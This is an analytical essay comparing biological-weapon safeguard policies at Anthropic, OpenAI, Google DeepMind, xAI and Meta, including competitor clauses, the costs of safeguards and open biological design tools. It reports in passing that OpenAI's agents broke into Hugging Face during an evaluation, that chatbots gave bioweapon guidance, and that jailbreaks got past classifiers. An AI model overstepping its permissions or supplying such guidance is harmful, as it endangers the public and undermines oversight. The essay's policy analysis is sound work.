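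In Anthropic's example of the doubling, the computing power used for training normally triples in a year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet this test, because progress does not increase in proportion to research effort.

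Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, and someone published a jailbreak that defeated all its classifiers. If the model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, Appendix A would not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. The company's plan to maintain ASL-3 protections would still give it reason to repair the classifiers quickly. Since version 3.1, of April 2026, it has also said that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, which is much weaker than its 2023 commitment to pause.

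Once a model is highly capable, the strong argument must cover catastrophic risk in general, including biological risk. Anthropic chose AI research as the trigger because rapid automated progress could bring on every other danger. That is a good reason to have a research trigger, but it does not explain why there is no biological one. Anthropic's history shows that the biological danger can come first, since the company applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, eighteen months before it declared the research threshold met.

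The remaining promise, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", does not require a highly capable model, so it could apply to biological safeguards now. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment in the meantime. A better biological classifier at another company could therefore oblige Anthropic to work on improving its own, but Anthropic could keep selling its less protected model while it did so.

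Even for highly capable models, the two promises to delay do not cover the most likely situation. They apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead of all its competitors or when all its close competitors are demonstrably careful. Neither applies if one close competitor has weak safeguards. If Anthropic cannot find out how good a competitor's safeguards are, it lacks the strong evidence needed for the second promise to apply, so it is also free to continue. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

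In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not met the research threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. In an outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

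On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

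The difference matters for Appendix A because only a model can be highly capable. A company that expects such models from its own research may be about to develop one, which would satisfy the first half of the condition for a company in the lead. The second half requires clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. The company probably could not meet it, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has observed that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. The promise about careful competitors would require strong evidence about the safeguards of every developer that close.

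On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to strengthen its security and alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's measures as voluntary actions. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a substantial commercial cost when no rule requires it. However, other developers and the public cannot rely on the company to delay again, since it would have broken no promise by starting in November.

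### The argument over version 3.0

Critics objected most to the loss of the duty to pause. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed version 3.0 among his reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic was. He accused it of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts the exchange. Amodei replied with his own list, which included very aggressive biological filtering, a delay in releasing Mythos and support for California's law on frontier AI. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had made sacrifices to do these things.

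Amodei and Calvin can both be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic does and Calvin what it has promised to do. The biological filters are the best evidence for Amodei's view, since Anthropic has kept them through every rewrite of its policy even though they annoy paying customers. But a promise matters most when the company would prefer to do something else, and Anthropic has not yet had to choose between keeping the filters and staying in business.

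Karnofsky defends the rewrite partly on grounds of honesty. He has reported that burdensome duties put pressure on staff to find models safe. If so, a threshold with milder consequences should produce more candid judgements. There has been some support for this since February 2026. In November, Anthropic declared the research threshold met based only on its expectations, in a document meant for investors, when it could have waited for a model that clearly qualified. The June judgement on Mythos 5 is evidence against his argument, since the company reached it only after rewriting the definition. Two judgements on different thresholds are too few to show which is typical.

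In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the continued ASL-3 protections and the recommendation of security at RAND's SL4. By August he was more sceptical about thresholds in general. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expected developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically fell short. He would still prefer them to honour a threshold when they think a crossing should not count. His prediction fits the novel-weapons revision fairly well, except that Anthropic made the change before announcing a judgement on Mythos 5 and never conceded that the model had crossed the earlier threshold.

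GovAI credits company frameworks like Anthropic's with serving as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If that is right, the early versions of Anthropic's policy influenced the law in a way that the company could not undo by rewriting the policy. However, these laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own frameworks.

Anthropic can still rewrite that framework quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it need not give advance notice. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it cannot veto changes to the policy.

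The company's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 brought in shareholders who may resist costly delays. Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) noted that the trust can be dissolved if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might use that power to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors it could not assure them that it would "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction".

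## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and the problem of rivals without safeguards

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors do, but its plans for biological safeguards do not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each kept some freedom to weaken their biological safeguards if other developers' models lack safeguards. The reasoning is that a company achieves little by turning away a dangerous person who can get the same help from another company.

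### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from 2023, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. It compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline like Anthropic's.

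A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the pathogens that the US Centers for Disease Control ranks as most dangerous. It also reaches the threshold if, once connected to laboratory tools, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help.

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also protect the weights during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic's policy no longer contains a comparable duty for biology.

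The High threshold is vague about how many novices must succeed. A model that helped one novice in a thousand make a weapon and a model that helped half of them would both fit the wording, though the second would be far more dangerous. Karnofsky's example avoided this by setting the chance of success at 10 percent.

OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. It first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with questions covering five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and may ask for deeper studies, including laboratory trials. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model warrants them and they are available.

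### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary rating

In April 2025, OpenAI still believed that its most advanced models could not pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. Three months later it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI rated High for biology.

The rating was a precaution. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4 two months before the rating. OpenAI had also argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in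 Biology*.

NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI protected the product. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid giving step-by-step instructions for risky laboratory work. An automated monitor flagged conversations about biology, and a further check assessed whether the answers went beyond what was allowed. OpenAI could suspend accounts, and it had a procedure for fixing weaknesses quickly. NTI called the approach commendable but thought the real test would be how the protections performed.

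### The Wall Street Journal's account

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed conversations and found some answers dangerously accurate.

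An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger". The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or plans that could harm people, and that it evaluates every model before release.

OpenAI had suspended the accounts involved but reported none of them to the authorities. American law did not require it to, and some of the users may have been curious or testing the system. But OpenAI had said publicly that it might notify law enforcement in egregious cases. If it considered none of these cases egregious, it should explain what would qualify.

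The Journal also reported that OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. The downgrade may matter more than the individual conversations, because the duties for a High model apply only while it has that rating. The main text of the *Preparedness Framework* explains how OpenAI decides that a model has crossed a threshold, but has no separate procedure for reversing the decision.

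A company needs to be able to lower a precautionary rating when better tests rule out the danger, because otherwise it would hesitate to give one. But outsiders can tell a correction from a convenient change only if the company publishes the new evidence.

Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. This is a real drawback of biological safeguards and an argument for managed access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run managed access programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

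The account does not establish how much the answers would have helped. The specialists judged only text, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with access to good models still mostly failed at the lab work. But the account does show that ChatGPT gave detailed answers to openly dangerous questions despite a High rating and a published list of protections.

### The clause about other developers

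In a section on marginal risk, OpenAI considers the possibility that another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Such a model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI could reduce it. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area of capability, subject to four conditions.

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred. If the rival has released its model, OpenAI can test it much as any customer could, and can examine it more closely if the weights are public, but it has no access to an unreleased model. In the post announcing the new framework, OpenAI mentioned only rivals that release such a system. Release is a better trigger because it is easier to check. Neither the framework nor the post requires anyone outside the company to confirm the finding.

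OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But if it measures the increase against a world that already contains the rival's unprotected model, the condition becomes easier to meet the more dangerous that model is. Several companies could also add a large risk between them even if each company's share looked negligible.

OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, which is a clear improvement on the 2010 American nuclear assurance, which the president could have altered without telling anyone. However, OpenAI does not have to give advance notice or say when it will restore the safeguards.

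Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. It added this condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it compares OpenAI with the company whose behaviour caused the problem. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 10 percent. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 20 percent and still be more protective, and only its own assessment of overall risk would prevent that.

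OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards because of a careless rival without invoking the competitor clause, which would be less visible and would not trigger the four conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. The framework would be firmer if it required OpenAI to disclose whenever a rival's model had affected its judgement.

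OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause publicly. In late 2026 it said that it had paused work on its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That pause concerned containment and security more than biology, but OpenAI's stated uncertainty about its rivals' standards suggests that "rigorously confirm" is a demanding condition.

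### Which version is in force

OpenAI announced changes to its safety rules on 18 August 2026, a month after learning that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite.

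The April 2025 version still appeared to be in force at the end of November 2026. OpenAI linked to it in September when rating a new model and, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, was still using the High and Critical levels on 5 November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it now also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

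The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, applies alongside the older policy. Its two upper tiers for biological weapons repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, but the obligations differ. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It has no competitor clause, but it also doesn't require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches the top tier. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

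If OpenAI used the competitor clause to weaken a biological safeguard, it would still have to satisfy its legal framework. A company could easily describe such a change as internal policy, so regulators would need to check whether the remaining risk was acceptable under the legal framework.

OpenAI's first Critical rating, which concerned cybersecurity, suggests how the duty to halt might work for biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Other work on Astra continued under stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

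Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. The company had specified its safeguards by the time of the formal rating, but if the duty began on 7 August, it continued some development while still working them out. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it explained the new safeguards in blog posts instead. The company slowed down, spent heavily on protections and then continued, whereas readers of the 2025 text might reasonably have expected a complete halt and a published standard for resuming.

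### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability, so the definition can cover a small increase in the chance of an epidemic or a larger one in the chance of a lesser attack. Google DeepMind has one such level and does not separate help for novices from the invention of new weapons, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have two levels.

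Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for these weapons and said it had taken precautions. If a model reaches the level, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal body must approve before a public release.

Google DeepMind is much less specific about rivals than OpenAI. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It also says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It does not promise to confirm what a rival has done, announce that it is relaxing a safeguard, or stay ahead of the least careful company. As with the Geneva reservations, the party that wants to be released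 from a commitment decides whether the others have complied. Because this condition covers the protocols as a whole, it is hard to say which of them Google DeepMind has unconditionally promised to follow.

xAI and Meta took different approaches in their 2025 frameworks. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a limit on the safeguarded system's behaviour, aiming for it to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Outsiders can understand such a figure easily, but it depends on which questions xAI asks and how hard the testers try to get around a refusal. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. That wording builds the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself. If another company had already released a model that enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own did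 not do so uniquely, and no duty would arise for it to suspend. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with influencing its own criteria for which risks to track, one of which is that the harm must be "net new".

### Whether rivals make restraint pointless

Supporters of competitor clauses rightly point out that the danger depends on every developer. According to The Irish Times, researchers at the University of Cambridge found that militants from the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek. No single company could have kept them from using AI. But a company can still be responsible for part of a risk it doesn't fully control, and the question is how large that part is.

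A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists, so estimates depend heavily on what the model is compared with. In April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to reports of dangerous chatbot answers by arguing that the information was already public and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). But public availability does not show that a model adds no risk, since models helped novices considerably in the computer-based experiments, where the comparison group had the internet. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one of the chatbots, said that it answered questions he had not thought to ask.

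Comparing a model with other companies' current models creates a further problem, because the baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten models appear in turn, each raising the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percent compared with the one before. Every developer can say that it added only that much, but the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10). OpenAI avoids this when it rates a model by comparing it with the tools of 2021, but the competitor clause brings the moving baseline back when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be.

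The next premise is that a company that restrains itself falls behind, earns less, and has less influence over standards and laws, while less careful companies gain. This is a serious argument against long unilateral pauses. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

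Biological safeguards usually do much less harm to a company's business than a pause, since they affect a narrow range of subjects that most customers never ask about. Anthropic found its classifiers affordable, and its leading Fable model falls back to the older Opus 4.8 for most requests about biology and chemistry. That must annoy some scientists, but it has not forced the company out of the market. Restraint can also increase a company's influence, as when other developers added biological classifiers after Anthropic did. If a company does lose influence, the public is worse off only if the company would have used that influence to make AI safer, and a company is poorly placed to judge that about itself.

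The premise that misusers will move to the model with the weakest safeguards has some direct support. When Claude refused questions from the platform involved in the chikungunya case, the platform sent them to a competitor's model. Some alternative models are also weakly protected. Vallance (2026) reported in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* that testers had got past the safeguards on two of Moonshot's Kimi models.

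But not everyone switches to a less protected model. The bird-flu scientist in Anthropic's cases carried on with weaker Claude models. The Boko Haram militants used products from several companies that had safeguards, so they did not settle on the least protected one. People may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, especially when, as the Wall Street Journal reported, the leading chatbots all have gaps. Those who switch may also end up with a less capable model.

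The premise is strongest for a determined, technically skilled user when an equally capable model has public weights and no working safeguards. It is much weaker for an impulsive novice, the kind of user the High threshold mainly concerns. A company that invokes a competitor clause should therefore show that the rival's model gives comparable help to the same kind of user, not just that the rival's safeguards are worse.

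### What safeguards are worth when misusers can switch

A calculation with invented figures shows how much switching matters. Suppose a company's biological safeguards cost $50 million a year. Without them, its model adds q to the annual probability of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The safeguards prevent half of that added risk if nobody switches to another model. Their expected annual benefit is then $500 billion times q, which exceeds their cost if q is greater than 1 in 10,000.

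Now suppose that 80 percent of the misusers whom the safeguards stop would switch to a rival and do just as well there. Only a fifth of the benefit remains, so q must exceed 5 in 10,000 for the safeguards to be worthwhile. In general, the condition is

q > C ÷ [r × (1 − s) × L]

where C is the yearly cost, r the share of the added risk that the safeguards would prevent without switching, s the share of blocked misusers who switch, and L the loss.

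| Share who switch to an equally useful model | Safeguards pay if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 percent | 2 in 10,000 |
| 80 percent | 5 in 10,000 |
| 95 percent | 20 in 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 100 in 10,000 |

Competitors therefore weaken the case for safeguards, but they come close to eliminating it only if nearly everyone switches. The quality of the rival model also matters. If 80 percent switch but are half as likely to succeed with the other model, the safeguards still prevent 60 percent as much harm as they would if no one switched, and q need only exceed about 1.7 in 10,000.

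Nobody knows the value of q, but the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough idea of its scale. The median expert's estimate of the annual epidemic risk rose by 120 in 10,000 when respondents assumed more capable models. If one leading company's unprotected model accounted for a tenth of that increase, q would be 12 in 10,000, and the safeguards would be worthwhile with 80 percent switching but not with 95 percent. The assumed loss is reasonable for the epidemic in the survey, since American regulators value preventing a death at $10 million or more, so preventing 100,000 deaths is worth at least $1 trillion. A pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 would cost far more and would lower every threshold in the table.

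The calculation includes losses to everyone, but the company pays the whole $50 million and would bear only a small part of the trillion-dollar loss. This gives it an incentive to overestimate how many misusers would switch, which is another reason for someone outside the company to check that estimate before the company relaxes a safeguard.

Switching also creates a collective problem, because each developer could correctly conclude that safeguards are not worth the cost if it acts alone, even when they would be if all developers acted together. Suppose five equally capable developers each have a q of 2 in 10,000. If one adopts safeguards alone and 80 percent of blocked misusers switch to another developer, it spends $50 million to prevent $20 million in expected losses. If all five adopt them, misusers gain nothing by switching among them, and the developers together spend $250 million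 to prevent $500 million in expected losses.

A clause that lets each company relax its safeguards when another does would keep them at the worse outcome. A promise to match better safeguards, which Anthropic makes in a weak form in Appendix A, could help them leave it, as could a common standard, which OpenAI now favours. OpenAI has proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, so that those taking more precautions are not at a disadvantage. InfoCom notes that OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

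## Commitments by makers of biological design tools

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run their chatbots on computers they control, so they can strengthen a biological safeguard after releasing a model. Many makers of biological design tools have no such control, because they publish their models for anyone to download and run.

### Who makes the tools

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general language models. Universities produced the vast majority, followed by research institutes and companies, but companies account for a much larger share of the 72 models that Epoch considers notable. About 58 percent come with public code for running them. Fewer than 4 percent are available only through an online interface, where the developer keeps control. About one model in five is an adaptation of an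 earlier one, and 58 of these adaptations derive from a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

University groups rarely have safety staff like those at large AI companies. To control who used its model, a group would have to run a server, check applicants and deal with complaints, perhaps for years after its research grant had run out. Publishing the model files costs almost nothing and brings the group citations.

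### Why thresholds for chatbots fit them badly

The lower biological thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI cover models that help novices, who gain little from a design tool. The companies' higher thresholds are more relevant to the danger from experts, but a realistic test would require skilled scientists to make and study hazardous designs in a laboratory.

Computing power is a poor guide to risk too. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) notes that these tools take less computation to train than language models. Where Epoch could estimate the amount, it ranged from 10^17 operations, which take one graphics processor about a day, to 10^24. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes, which adjusted for the field's smaller scale. But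 Epoch thinks the supply of good data limits biological models more than computing power does, so a small model trained on unusually informative data could be more worrying than a large one.

Chatbot safeguards do not transfer well to biological design tools. A chatbot can refuse a request because the user has put it into words. A genomic model takes in one sequence and returns another, with nothing to indicate what the user wants it for, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that such a model cannot refuse in any useful sense. Filtering the output is also difficult because, as Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist*, nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do.

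A tool can also become more dangerous after its maker has tested it, if language models let people with less training use it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), general-purpose AI agents can already make an initial choice among several biological tools and operate them.

### The 2024 community commitments

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. The discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, a statement for the field of protein design dated 8 March 2024. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at the start, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. GeekWire reported that nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signers. By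 April 2025 the statement had 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, and researchers at the Arc Institute, EvolutionaryScale and Google DeepMind. The signatories joined as individuals, so their commitments do not bind their employers.

The signatories made ten voluntary commitments. Some concern general conduct, such as doing research that benefits society, helping in disease outbreaks and reporting worrying behaviour. Others concern the tools and commit signatories to evaluate their software, help improve evaluation methods, review risks at regular secure meetings and tell others about the risks of their work. The firmest commitment is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazardous sequences. It is unconditional, and compliance could be checked against a laboratory's purchase records.

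The fifth commitment comes closest to being conditional. Signatories promise to evaluate their software continuously and to "seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks". One option they list is limiting the release of a system whose risks they cannot resolve. They put this more strongly in the statement of values, where they write that developers should limit access to any system with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

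The trigger is therefore a risk that someone has identified, considers meaningful and cannot resolve, and the required action is to limit access. In practice, the group that built the tool judges the risk, since the statement calls for expert evaluation but does not say who should appoint the experts. Signatories may carry out each commitment in whatever way is "appropriate for them", and they will revise the text "as needed".

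The word "identified" is the weakest part of the trigger, because a group that runs no tests will identify no risks. The promise to evaluate is meant to prevent this, but it sets no minimum amount of testing. Signatories also say an assessment should consider what a release adds to existing risks. A group could therefore argue that its tool is safe to publish because a similar one is already public.

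The statement also starts from a presumption of openness. Its signatories believe that the benefits of sharing scientific methods "strongly outweigh potential risks", so anyone who wants a restriction has to show that it is needed. Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the company had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. The scientists' choice was reasonable for the tools of early 2024, which they thought did far more good than harm, but it would be harder to defend for a tool whose dangers nobody had examined.

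The public record on compliance consists mostly of accounts of meetings. *Biodesign in Focus* (2025), from Rosetta Commons, a network of protein-design laboratories, describes an event at which the network and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines, restated their support for the commitments. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* lists actions for scientists, policymakers and funders recommended at a January 2025 workshop. These meetings show continued interest, but they do not establish which signatories have evaluated their tools. The commitments do not require anyone to report whether they have done so.

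### Surveys of the tools

Surveys of published tools give some indirect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The figure seems to come from Epoch's earlier dataset. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which introduced that dataset, reported that fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models had safeguards, but that the most capable models tended to have more of them.

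Epoch's larger survey found safeguards in a similar share of models overall, 3.2 percent, but more than half of the models with safeguards were leading language models. Among the other biological models the share was 1.4 percent, which implies about 17 models. The true number may be somewhat higher, because developers may use safeguards without describing them in a paper, and Epoch may have missed some that were described. It used a language model to extract the information from papers, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, but it did not check most of the other entries as closely.

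Many tools may not need safeguards. A model that predicts how well a drug binds to a human protein, for example, is of little use to someone planning an epidemic. The lack of risk assessments is more troubling, because a developer has to consider a tool's risks before concluding that it is harmless. Only 2.5 percent of the models had a documented assessment before release, and about a dozen of those were not leading language models. Epoch did not separate signatories of the 2024 commitments from other developers, so its figures cannot show how many signatories broke their commitments.

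The *International AI Safety Report* also states that 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5 percent of these were fully open source. Both figures come from the Global Risk Index, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and studied 57 at the frontier of the field more closely. They rated 13 of the 57 (23 percent) "red", meaning a high priority for safeguards, and another 15 "amber", meaning that each needed a review of its own. Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5 percent) were fully open source.

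The numbers are so small that moving a single tool out of the open category would cut the second percentage by almost eight points. RAND also rated tools partly on their accessibility, along with their abilities and technical maturity, so open tools may have been more likely to receive a red rating.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that researchers in the same study found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and how accessible it was. Developers apparently did not restrict access to the riskier tools more than the others. This is compatible with Epoch's observation that capable models tend to have more safeguards, since a developer can remove dangerous data from the training set and still publish the model. The ratings are only a first screening, and Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation of the project, called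 for urgent and deeper testing of the priority tools.

### What the tools have designed

Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from ΦX174, a small and well-studied phage. When they built and tested the designs, 16 produced viable phages that could infect and kill *E. coli*. Earlier models had designed single proteins or small groups of genes, so designing a whole working virus was a considerable advance, and it suggests that the field is moving quickly.

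These phages cannot infect people, and designing one is much easier than designing a human pathogen. A later study found that Evo 2 produced viable phage genomes only within a narrow range around known sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. One obstacle is that current models are poor at predicting how a microbe causes disease, as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies study, noted.

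Experts disagree about how worrying this is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which appeared before the phage experiments, argued that the evidence was thin and existing tools posed no immediate risk. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead thought that such tools might pose greater risks than chatbots and would probably need their own policies. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on safeguards, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, developers still have time to decide how they would handle a tool that crossed one.

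### Leaving dangerous data out of training

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, but left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. EvolutionaryScale, a company, removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences before training the public version of its protein model, ESM3. Only about six of the roughly 17 biological models with safeguards in Epoch's survey exclude training data in this way.

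Data exclusion suits a developer that wants to publish its work, because nobody has to vet users or monitor what they do. Scientists in most fields lose little. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a 2024 NTI paper, listed excluding virus and toxin data as an option, but claimed only that it might prevent dangerous designs.

Excluding human viruses from a model's training data most hurts scientists who study those viruses. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A model trained without human viruses is likely to be worse at such tasks, so a developer that excludes them to avoid helping someone start an epidemic also loses some of the model's usefulness for fighting epidemics.

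If a developer publishes a model's weights, further training can restore abilities that the developer withheld by excluding data. Data exclusion may still deter casual users, but trained scientists have the most to gain from a design tool and are also the most likely to be able to undo the restriction. For this reason, Epoch warns that a safeguard on a tool does not prove that people cannot misuse it. A developer that keeps the weights private can rely on data exclusion more safely, because it decides who may modify the model.

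### Managed access

Google DeepMind took this more cautious course with AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. Bengio and colleagues report that the company has restricted the tool to selected researchers. In laboratory tests on seven targets, AlphaProteo's designs bound between 3 and 300 times more strongly than those of earlier methods. A spokesperson told GeekWire in 2024 that Google DeepMind was committed to safe and responsible deployment and had consulted widely before releasing an earlier model, AlphaFold. A company may also want to keep a valuable drug-design tool to itself, so a restriction alone doesn't show that it is concerned about weapons.

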